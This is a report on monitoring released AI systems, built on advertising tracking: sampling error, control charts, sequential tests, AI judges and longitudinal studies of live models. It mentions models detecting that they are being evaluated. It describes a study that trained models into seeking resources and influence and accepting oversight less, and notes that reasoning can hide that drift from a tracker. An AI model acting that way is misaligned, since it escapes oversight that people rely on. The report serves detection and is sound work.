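# Advertising trackers and consumer panels as a model for monitoring released AI systems

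## How advertising is tracked after launch, and what there is to track in a released AI system

Advertising tracking is research that measures a campaign after its launch, usually by asking consumers the same questions every week or quarter. Advertisers use it to learn whether people have noticed the advertising, remember the brand and are more inclined to buy it. The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) also counts other repeated measures, such as social media monitoring, as tracking if researchers report them as a trend.

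Providers of AI systems face a comparable task. They test a system before release, and then very many people use it in ways the tests did not anticipate, while the providers keep changing it. How far can the advertisers' designs be used to monitor both how such systems behave and what happens to the people who use them? In this report, a tracker is any study that repeats the same measurement over time to detect change, and an item is one question, prompt or task in a tracker.

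### Testing before launch and after it

Advertisers pre-test commercials before they air by showing rough or finished versions to a sample of consumers, so they can drop the weak ones and fix the rest. Post-testing starts once the public can see the advertising, and tracking is its main form. According to Decision Analyst's *Advertising Tracking*, a guide by the head of an American research agency, advertisers need both because a pre-test cannot perfectly predict how a commercial will perform on air. The agency sells tracking, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible because watching a commercial at a researcher's request is different from half-watching television.

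*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same case for AI. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Developers run most pre-release evaluations in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use, and an AI system may give different outputs to the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated. This ability is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model then behaves differently. Advertising has no equivalent, because a commercial cannot detect whether its viewer is a shopper or a research subject.

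### Three designs for measuring after launch

Continuous tracking came out of a practical problem at Cadbury, the British confectioner. Cadbury was spending huge sums on television advertising across many brands and wanted to know when to move from one execution of a campaign to the next. Pincott, in *A Dynamic Future for Tracking*, recalls that most observers assumed advertisements wore out, but that there was no tried method for working out when. Maurice Millward and Gordon Brown, who had worked together in the research department of General Foods, founded the firm Millward Brown in Leamington Spa in 1973. Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2020) of Brown says that Millward dealt with sampling and other technical problems while Brown concentrated on the ideas. The firm put its first continuous study into the field in 1976. Brown also used his numbers to dispute the London agencies'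 belief that consumers were highly involved with advertising.

In continuous tracking, researchers interview a small new sample every day or every week. Because the respondents differ each time, this repeated cross-sectional design shows change in the population but not in any one person. If awareness of a brand rises from 30% to 35%, researchers cannot tell whether 5% of people learned the name or 15% learned it and 10% forgot it. The unbroken record limits how much one week of bad publicity or bad weather affects the overall results. Analysts can also compare it with sales and advertising spending, which are continuous too.

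The alternative is to measure in waves, which are single rounds of measurement repeated every three or six months, for example. This is also called "pulsed" tracking, or "dips". Each wave usually draws a fresh sample, so this too is a repeated cross-section, but with gaps between measurements. Researchers can place one wave just before a burst of advertising and another just after, with enough interviews in each for a precise comparison. However, they miss anything that rises and falls between waves, and a chance event during a wave can distort the whole reading. TRA, a research agency, recommends dips for slow-moving categories and tight budgets, and advises clients to time them around known events such as launches, which assumes that clients know when those events will occur.

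Brandspeak's *How Much Does Brand Tracking Cost?* (2026) prices a single wave among British consumers at £10,000 to £25,000, a programme of four waves a year at £30,000 to £60,000, and continuous tracking at upwards of £20,000 to £30,000 a year. Both Brandspeak and Decision Analyst describe continuous tracking as more expensive than waves, even though these figures make it look cheaper. The prices probably cover different numbers of interviews. Brandspeak considers 300 to 500 interviews enough for a basic national wave. Four waves of 400 make 1,600 interviews a year, which is about 31 a week if spread over 52 weeks. That is too few to show much, so agencies pool several weeks into a rolling window and lose some of the precise timing that continuous tracking is bought for.

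Sampling error is the chance difference between one sample and the next. It determines a design's minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a null test, researchers measure an unchanged system twice to see how much apparent change is noise.

A panel is a group of respondents whom researchers measure repeatedly. In *Pre-post vs. post-only studies*, Bruzzone describes the simplest version, with one interview before the advertising and one after it. The researcher can then count the people who did not name the brand before, noticed the advertising, and named the brand afterwards. Bruzzone, who ran a firm that tracks advertising, calls this the most expensive approach and also the most conclusive. However, it does not record what happened to the panel between interviews. It also risks panel conditioning, in which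 being measured changes respondents' later answers or behaviour. For example, someone who has been asked about a brand may pay more attention to its next commercial. Bruzzone's remedy is a matched group that researchers interview only once, after the campaign.

A single survey after the campaign, comparing people who noticed the advertising with people who did not, costs less than a panel. The standard objection is that people who already like a brand are more likely to notice its commercials, so the comparison would show a benefit even if the advertising did nothing. Bruzzone answers with data on 58 commercials from the 2004 Super Bowl, where differences in how many people used the product accounted for less than 2% of the differences in how many recognised the commercial. But this compares one commercial with another, and a brand's own buyers could still notice its commercial more than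 other viewers do. More directly relevant is Bruzzone's finding that for 16% of Super Bowl commercials, people who had noticed the commercial were less likely to name the brand first than people who had not. A strong and general bias towards existing fans should have made such cases rarer. This evidence supports using the single survey to rank commercials, but it doesn't establish that any one of them had an effect.

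### What a tracker asks

Most trackers share a core of questions, and their order matters. Researchers begin with unaided awareness, asking which names come to mind in the category. For aided awareness, they read out or show a list of brands and ask which ones the respondent has heard of. They ask about advertising in the same two ways. To measure purchase intention, they ask how likely respondents would be to buy each of several brands if they were in the market for the product today. They show the commercial only after these questions, and measure ad recognition by asking whether the respondent has seen it before. Showing it earlier would prompt respondents with the brand's name and bias their answers to the awareness questions.

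Recognition questions are useful because people remember advertising poorly. Bruzzone warns that a respondent who reports seeing advertising for Brand X in the past month may be thinking of a campaign from a year ago or of a competitor's. Showing respondents the actual commercial separates the people it reached from those it missed much more cleanly. This measures exposure, or how much of the supposed cause a person or market received. Where the advertiser can arrange it, researchers get firmer evidence from a holdout, a randomly chosen group that does not get the advertising and can be compared with those who do.

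Decision Analyst adds questions on what message people took from the advertising, what they think of the brand, whether they have tried it and how much of it they use. These measures change at very different speeds. Brand image typically takes one to two years of consistent advertising to shift measurably, so six months without change means little. The measures can also be checked against one another. If awareness of the brand rises while awareness of its advertising falls, something other than the advertising is probably responsible. Tracking works only if the method stays constant, so Decision Analyst wants the questionnaire, the sample definition, the coding and even the research company to remain the same from year to year. Otherwise, small differences in procedure can look like changes in the market.

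### What can change in a released AI system

A released AI system is everything a user interacts with, including the model weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (instructions the provider puts before each conversation), the settings, tools and filters, and the interface. The software and instructions around the model are called the product layer, which can change while the weights stay the same.

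Changes to that layer alone led to weeks of complaints in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users could switch it back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to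 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model weights stayed the same throughout. The API, the interface through which developers send requests to the model from their own programs, was also unchanged. A tracker that put its items to the API every morning would therefore have shown no change during the episode. Quarterly waves on 1 March and 1 June would have missed all three faults, even if they had tested Claude Code itself. At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problem. The three faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a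 vague general decline.

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, according to release notes that tech234a reposted in *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026). Using the API therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged model. Some updates are silent, meaning that the provider does not announce them, and some of these are announced later. ChatGPT had been using a new version of GPT-4o since the week before OpenAI announced it on 12 August 2024, and Digital Trends (2024) reported that the company declined to specify exactly what was different.

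System prompts change more often than models do, and outsiders see only some of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a prompt update on 22 January 2026 that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, turned this archive into a dated history that lets readers compare successive versions. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version for each current model, which the company uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish there.

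The sources that users connect to a system add variation that no central record could capture. In October 2026 ChatGPT users became able to link their iCloud mail and calendars, and OpenAI extended bank account linking to Americans on the free plan. Two people who type the same question may then get different answers because their inboxes differ. Users also do not all have the same system on the same day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe how GPT-6 reached the Chat tab on 7 October for paying users and from the next day for others, with GPT-6 Sol for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for free ones. Nine days later the company began giving GPT-6 Pro faster responses and the ability to run several agents in parallel, again without changing its name.

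Users also change as they learn what a system is good for and give it different work, and as new kinds of people start using it. Conjointly, a survey company, ran 14 waves of questions about AI among Americans between June 2023 and December 2025. Use grew, but concern about AI and the wish to halt its development stayed high. Tracking use alone would have suggested that the public was growing more favorable toward AI.

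### Two kinds of respondent

An AI tracker has most of the same parts as an advertising tracker, but the respondent has two counterparts: the model that researchers question and the person who uses it.

| Part | Advertising tracker | Tracker that questions the model | Tracker that follows users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A consumer from the target audience | A model, reached through a particular product or API with particular settings | A person who uses the system, or a comparable person who does not |
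| Questionnaire | Awareness, recognition, purchase intention, usage | A set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule | Survey questions, tests of skill, records of use |
| Exposure | Advertising seen, or money spent on it in a region | The update or setting under study | Amount and kind of AI use, and the version used |
| Outcome | Awareness, intention, sales | Accuracy, refusals, tone, unsafe behaviour | Reliance, skill, opinions, wellbeing |
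| Client | The advertiser, who can replace the advertisement | The provider, who can alter the system within days; or a business customer, regulator or researcher, who usually cannot | The same parties, and also employers, schools and health services |

The two AI columns need different evidence. A model may answer medical questions more accurately in June than in March while its users grow worse at judging when to see a doctor, and neither measurement could replace the other. Rao and colleagues similarly distinguish functionality monitoring, which asks whether a system still works as intended, from human factors monitoring, which measures how people and the system interact. Human factors made up a larger share of their workshop participants' comments than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. Their definition covers only the system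 and whatever interacts with it directly. It excludes adoption and wider social trends, and therefore much of what a user panel might measure.

The comparison with advertising is weakest in that a released AI system can change while it is being tracked. Advertisers track people to judge an advertisement that stays the same. Cadbury's commercial was the same film in its twentieth week as in its first, so a change in the film could not explain why viewers' response faded. AI monitors often track the product itself. A tracker that questions the model is meant to detect changes in its answers, and it can do so if the test items and means of access stay constant. A tracker that follows users, however, cannot rely on the product staying the same, as Cadbury's study did. If people report in October that they rely on a chatbot more than they did in June, they may have changed their habits, or the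 provider may have changed the chatbot. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a dated record of which system each person was using, and every unannounced update leaves a gap in that record.

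## How small a change repeated measurement can detect

A dated record of updates is useful only if researchers can tell a real change in their results from sampling error. A short calculation gives the size of that error, which depends mostly on how many interviews they do.

### The error in one reading

Suppose that 40% of a population knows a brand. Researchers score each respondent 1 for knowing it and 0 for not knowing it, so the average score is the share who know it, p. A respondent who knows the brand scores 1 − p above the average, and one who does not scores p below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how common each kind of respondent is gives the variance of a single score, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If respondents are independent of one another, averaging n of them divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard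 error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 interviews a week, the standard error is √(0.24 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so one week's reading has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Pooling four weeks gives 400 interviews, a standard error of 2.4 points and a margin of about 5 points. Halving the margin always takes four times as many interviews. *Survey Sample Size and Weighting*, a course text, discusses a poll that put support for impeachment at 51%. To show that this was a majority, the pollsters would have needed a margin of one point, which takes about 9,600 interviews.

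### The error in a comparison

When researchers compare two readings from a tracker, the variances of the two errors add. The standard error of the difference between two weeks of 100 interviews each is therefore √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 13.6 points. But if awareness had really risen by 13.6 points, half of all samples would show a smaller rise, and researchers would miss the change. For them to detect a change 80% of the time, it must be 0.84 standard errors larger than this threshold. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is about 19 points between two single weeks and just under 10 between two four-week pools.

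Two basic quarterly waves of 400 interviews each also have a minimum detectable change of almost 10 points. Detecting 5 points would take about 1,500 interviews in each wave, and detecting 2 points about 9,400. This may be partly why Decision Analyst expects brand image to shift so slowly. A campaign could move brand image by three points in six months, and an ordinary survey would probably miss the change.

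### What a rolling average costs

In the example above, a four-week rolling average halves the margin of error but is slower to show changes. If awareness jumps from 40% to 48% in one week and stays there, the four-week average reads 42%, 44%, 46% and finally 48%. If awareness falls back to 40% after one week, the average rises by only 2 points, well within its margin of error, and stays up for four weeks. The first three weeks also have no average, a gap that StatsRef's *Moving averages* notes for any window of this kind.

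Rolling averages also look steadier than the data behind them. Neighbouring points share three-quarters of their interviews, so one unusually high week raises four points in a row and then drops out. On a chart, this can look like the effect of a short campaign. A fair comparison needs points at least four weeks apart, so that their windows share no weeks.

### Why checking every day produces false alarms

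At the 5% significance level, about one test in 20 will look significant when nothing has changed. An analyst who tests fresh data every day will get a false alarm about every 20 days. The chance of at least one is 64% within 20 days and 99% within 90. Asking many questions has the same effect. A wave with 20 unrelated questions produces one false alarm on average, and an analyst who reports only the significant result will mislead the client. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, corrects for this by adjusting every comparison in the set, including those the user might have left out of the report.

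Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in AI monitoring. Many companies use an AI judge, a second model that scores the product's answers, and watch the average score. A common way to check the judge is to test its recent scores against human ratings at the 5% level every time a new observation arrives. Li ran this procedure on 60 simulated streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams of assistant replies and 67% of the streams of summaries. Each stream allowed about 240 tests, so if the tests had been independent, almost every stream would have had a false alarm. The actual rates were probably lower because successive tests shared most of their data.

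### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories faced this problem long before advertisers did, and their standard solution is the control chart. An inspector plots each reading and acts only if it falls more than three standard errors from the normal level. For the weekly awareness survey, those limits are roughly 25% and 55%. If nothing changes, a reading falls outside them once in 370 weeks on average, instead of once in 20. But small changes take a long time to detect. If awareness rises by 5 points, about one standard error, it takes 44 weeks on average for a reading to fall outside the limits.

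A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, catches small lasting changes sooner by adding up deviations that are too small to matter individually. Suppose the normal level is 40%, the weekly standard error is 5 points in round numbers, and the researchers want to catch a rise of 5 points. They choose an allowance of half that rise, 2.5 points. Each week they add the amount by which the reading exceeds 42.5% to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it would become negative. They raise the alarm when the total passes 25 points, or five standard errors. With invented readings, the calculation looks like this:

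| Week | Awareness | Reading minus 42.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 46% | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 44% | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 49% | +6.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42% | −0.5 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 47% | +4.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 45% | +2.5 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 50% | +7.5 | 25.5 (alarm) |

No single reading came near the control chart's upper limit of 55%, but the running total passed 25 in week 9. It last rose from zero in week 3, which gives a rough date for the change. Researchers can compare that date with a log of campaigns or software updates. The total grew by 25.5 points over seven weeks, so readings averaged about 3.6 points above 42.5%, which puts awareness at about 46% now. A second running total, for readings below 37.5%, detects falls.

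The allowance of half the target change comes from the theory of sequential tests. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, a chart with this allowance detects a change of the target size with the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms. The international standard on CUSUM charts, summarised in iTeh's *Control charts*, covers yes/no results as well as measurements, so the method suits both awareness questions and pass-or-fail tasks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, compares the average number of readings before an alarm. The first column below converts its figures to the awareness survey.

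| True change | Control chart | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 2.5 points | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 5 points | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 15 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The weighted average in the last column gives the newest reading a weight of 20% and the previous average 80%, so old readings fade out gradually. The plain control chart detects large changes fastest, and many factories run it alongside a CUSUM. Operators can also start the CUSUM's total at half the alarm level after a repair, in case the repair failed. This shortens the average delay in detecting a one-standard-error change from 10.4 readings to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. An AI provider that has just reversed a faulty update could start its CUSUM the same way.

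All these figures assume that the researchers know the normal level, but in practice they have to estimate it. Four weeks of interviews before a campaign estimate it only to within 5 points. If the estimate is 2.5 points too low, the CUSUM counts the error as a real rise, and the average time to a false alarm falls from 465 weeks to 38. A long baseline period is worth paying for because it makes such errors smaller.

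A baseline is harder to establish for AI systems. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical methods usually work only if the pattern of results before the change is known or has a simple form, which is impractical for free text. Thresholds that suit one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It caught 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not deteriorated.

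A tracker that covers more systems needs stricter limits to avoid false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 live AI services every hour for more than four months, or over 4,500 comparisons a day. Limits of three standard errors would have produced about 12 false alarms a day even if the data were normally distributed and no service had changed. The paper reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and also exceeded a fixed minimum.

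### Tests that allow constant checking

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and its design controls only how long that takes on average. Some sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising one. Li's method works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. An analyst who raises an alarm only when that happens can therefore check after every observation and still keep the total risk of a false alarm within that limit.

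Li set the limit on false alarms at 10% and observed them on 3% of unchanged streams. The betting method detected a subtle real change in 97% of streams of assistant replies, but took a median of about 500 items to do so. A relative of CUSUM, which Li had calibrated to the same limit, detected the change in only 8%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general task as detecting a shift while balancing false alarms against delay, and warns that successive results from an AI system may depend on one another. Treating them as independent, like separate interviews, may then produce overconfident conclusions.

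### When the respondent is a model

A model can answer the same question a thousand times in an afternoon without getting bored, so it might seem that sample size no longer matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why it does. A model's score on a question has two parts: how well it does on that question on average, and the luck of the particular run. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall score is

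(variance between questions + run-to-run variance / K) / n

Repeating questions reduces only the run-to-run part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction has to come from adding new questions.

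A tracker has an advantage over a single test because it can ask the model the same questions each time. Hard questions are hard in both rounds, so much of the variation between questions cancels when the rounds are compared. Miller recommends calculating the change on each question before averaging. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, this halves the variance of the comparison. This matters for small faults such as the line in Claude Code's system prompt that was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation. At a pass rate of about 60%, detecting a 3-point drop with separate sets of tasks would take about 4,200 tasks in each round. But an update may affect some questions much more than others, so asking a short list very often gives a precise estimate for that list but a poor one for other questions.

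A model's answers can vary substantially from run to run even when the model has not changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, gave two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and many users expect identical answers at zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini, or about seven different answers in 30 runs, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Nicholson reworded the prompts slightly, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different. These figures count any difference in wording, and many of the answers probably meant the same thing. A tracker should therefore compare the meaning of answers, because one that looked for exact matches would raise alarms constantly.

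Lowering the temperature to steady the results is not a good solution either. Miller points out that it changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the variation between questions, because the model may now always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that repeating the questions cannot remove.

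Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, found that rewording prompts shifted answers in ways that differed between models, though most of the models were small or old. Asking each question in several wordings therefore protects a tracker against one unlucky phrase. It also enlarges the sample, but the extra answers are not independent evidence, because a model that misunderstands a question in one wording will often misunderstand it in another. Researchers have to treat each group of related questions as a cluster when they calculate the standard error. When Miller did this for a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages, it grew from 0.86 to 1.62. Surveys that interview several members of one household need the same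 correction.

### Errors from an AI judge

When there are thousands of answers, another model usually judges whether each one is good. The judge's random mistakes add noise. A constant bias matters less, because a judge that is too generous by the same amount in June and July still gives a fair estimate of the change. The serious problem is a judge that changes. When Li replaced the Gemini model used as judge with a newer one, most average scores rose, by up to 7 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the original judge stricter instructions lowered the overall score for summaries by 23 points, which a company watching only the average would have mistaken for a large decline in its product.

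Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. The product cannot affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. With 200 such answers and a check after every fifth item, the method correctly attributed the change to the stricter judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in every run on summaries. The checks must be frequent. In a simulation with 50 fixed answers and a check after every twentieth item, the main monitor usually raised its alarm first and wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The human ratings must also remain a good standard, so researchers would have to collect new ones if their idea of a good answer changed.

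### Kaplan's test of a drifting model

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied most of these precautions to test whether outsiders can detect that further training has made a model less trustworthy. Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such phase. The main questionnaire on self-interest used 30 question stems, each with six paraphrases, to test whether the model would decline chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task required. A second questionnaire of the same size covered acceptance of human oversight, and a third consisted of 35 harmful requests. Another model classified the replies. When it scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

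Kaplan first ran a null test, putting every question twice to each of 40 configurations, where a configuration is a particular model with particular training and settings. The true difference between two samples from one configuration is zero, whatever the judge's biases. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but positive and negative differences largely cancelled, and the average across all 40 configurations was 0.6. At the 5% level, 2 of the 40 comparisons should look significant by chance, and 2 did. For oversight 1 did, and for harmful requests none did. Kaplan's earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), ran the same check on 220 prompts and found a difference of −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

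In the null test, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons on self-interest, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore improve precision far more than improving the classifier. In some comparisons the paraphrases overlapped heavily, which increased the variance up to threefold. At the upper end, 180 prompts provided about as much information as 60 independent ones.

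Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by training each model further on 6,000 medical questions, a chosen share of them with subtly harmful answers and the rest with correct ones. Kaplan compared each model with a version trained on correct answers only, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of the extra training. The design could detect changes of about 3 points on self-interest when Qwen reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it did not, and 8 to 11 points in Llama.

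The formula for the standard error explains much of this range. The term p(1 − p) is almost five times as large for Llama, which gave the safe answer about 63% of the time, as for Qwen with reasoning, which gave it about 95% of the time. Detecting a 5-point change in the noisier cases would have taken 50 to 140 stems instead of 30. For the harmful requests, which had only 35 questions and no paraphrases, the smallest detectable changes were 11 to 23 points. Much rarer behaviour needs far larger samples. By Kaplan's estimate, telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

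The main result, in percentage points of change on the self-interest questions, was as follows:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

After training on 75% harmful answers, Qwen showed no detectable change when it reasoned before answering. Its rate of safe answers differed by 1.2 points, which was within the noise, and Kaplan could rule out a change larger than about 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the same model gave the safe answer 30 points less often. Its measured internal activity had also moved most of the way towards that of the model trained only on harmful answers, so the training had changed it.

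In a further experiment, letting the model reason for 256 tokens, perhaps a couple of hundred words, cut the shift at this dose from 21 points to 5. Kaplan could not establish why. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let its original safety training take effect. Reasoning also pushed every version towards perfect scores, which left less room for differences to appear, but that cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

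A tracker with a small minimum detectable change can still miss a large change. Kaplan's most precise measurements, with reasoning on, missed a shift that the less precise ones detected easily. Providers also change reasoning settings, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. A tracker should test each setting that people use and report the results separately.

Combining different questions into one score can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18. Li found that a monitor of pooled scores never detected simulated faults confined to one topic.

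Kaplan tested two small open models and caused the drift on purpose, mostly with one training run at each dose. The results do not show how far a commercial provider's ordinary updates move these scores, or whether reasoning would conceal as much in a larger model. The questions also looked like tests, which could affect the scores of a model that behaves differently when it recognises one.

In the experiment, readings of the same unmodified Qwen also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest change the design could detect. This error would affect any long-running tracker, and two samples from one server on one afternoon would miss it. A tracker that runs for months needs to repeat its null test on different days and, where possible, on different servers before anyone interprets a change of that size.

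## Asking live AI models the same questions every day

In 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so the score measured only how often the model answered yes. After Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They traced part of this drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

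The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Someone reading the answer would hardly notice the marks, but they would break software that ran the code automatically.

The prime-number test could not distinguish a loss of skill from a new habit of answering "no". Huang (2026) measured such habits in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked both whether the models approved of an action and whether they opposed it, and reversed the order of the options. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored 0.91, of which 0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. If an update changed such a preference, a tracker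 that used only one form of each question could wrongly report a change of moral opinion. Asking half the questions in reverse would guard against this error.

### Twelve models during an election

Chen and colleagues tested models at only two points in time. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had no internet access, and a ninth, from Perplexity, had built-in web search. The researchers made the other three by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google search. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They spent $33,482, on top of $11,300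 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

They divided their questions according to what ought to change the answers:

| Type of question | Number | Example | What a change in the answers could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should respond to events | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | News reached the model, or the system changed |
| About the election, but should not respond to events | 158 | What was the debate about healthcare before 2024? | The system changed |
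| Unrelated baseline | 32 | School mathematics, medicine, general knowledge | The system changed in a way not limited to the election |

An advertiser can set up a similar control by asking about brands that are not advertising. If awareness of those brands rises along with awareness of the advertised one, the sample or the questionnaire has probably changed. In the election study, a change in the control answers could come from the model or from a fault in the researchers' software, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

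The models without internet access should have given steady answers even to the event questions, because no news could reach them. The researchers also had only 45 control questions a day to compare with 415 event questions, because they saved money by asking the baseline questions and 113 of the 158 stable election questions once a week.

To compare free-text answers, Cen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the same model's average answer to that question over the whole period. If a model had changed permanently halfway through, in mid-September, the chart would have stayed flat, because the old and new answers would have been equally far from the average. Comparing each day's answer with those from the first few weeks would have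 avoided this problem.

### Three sudden changes, one explanation

Answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Cen and colleagues could explain only the October shift. They had been requesting GPT-4o by its general name, which OpenAI redirected from the May version to the August version between 2 and 3 October. The October shift appeared only in GPT-4o's results, which is consistent with this explanation.

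On 3 September, several Claude and GPT models began answering differently, mainly on questions that asked for predictions. The changes were small but persistent. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually began its answer to a question about how men and women would vote by explaining that an accurate prediction was impossible. Afterwards it more often began with an apology. Cen and colleagues conclude that outside events did not cause the shift, since these models had no access to the news, but they do not identify the cause.

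The researchers' own software is the most likely cause. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so it would be a coincidence if both changed several models on the same day. The researchers were also requesting dated versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic should not have replaced. According to a footnote, they switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September and queried it in the same way as the models without internet access. So someone was probably editing that part of the software on the day of the shift and could have changed something else in it.

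The GPT-4o results also fit this explanation. GPT-4o's answers to event questions shifted when the researchers queried it directly, but not when they used the separate program that gave it web search. A change inside GPT-4o should have affected both sets of answers, although the extra noise from web search could have hidden the shift in the second set.

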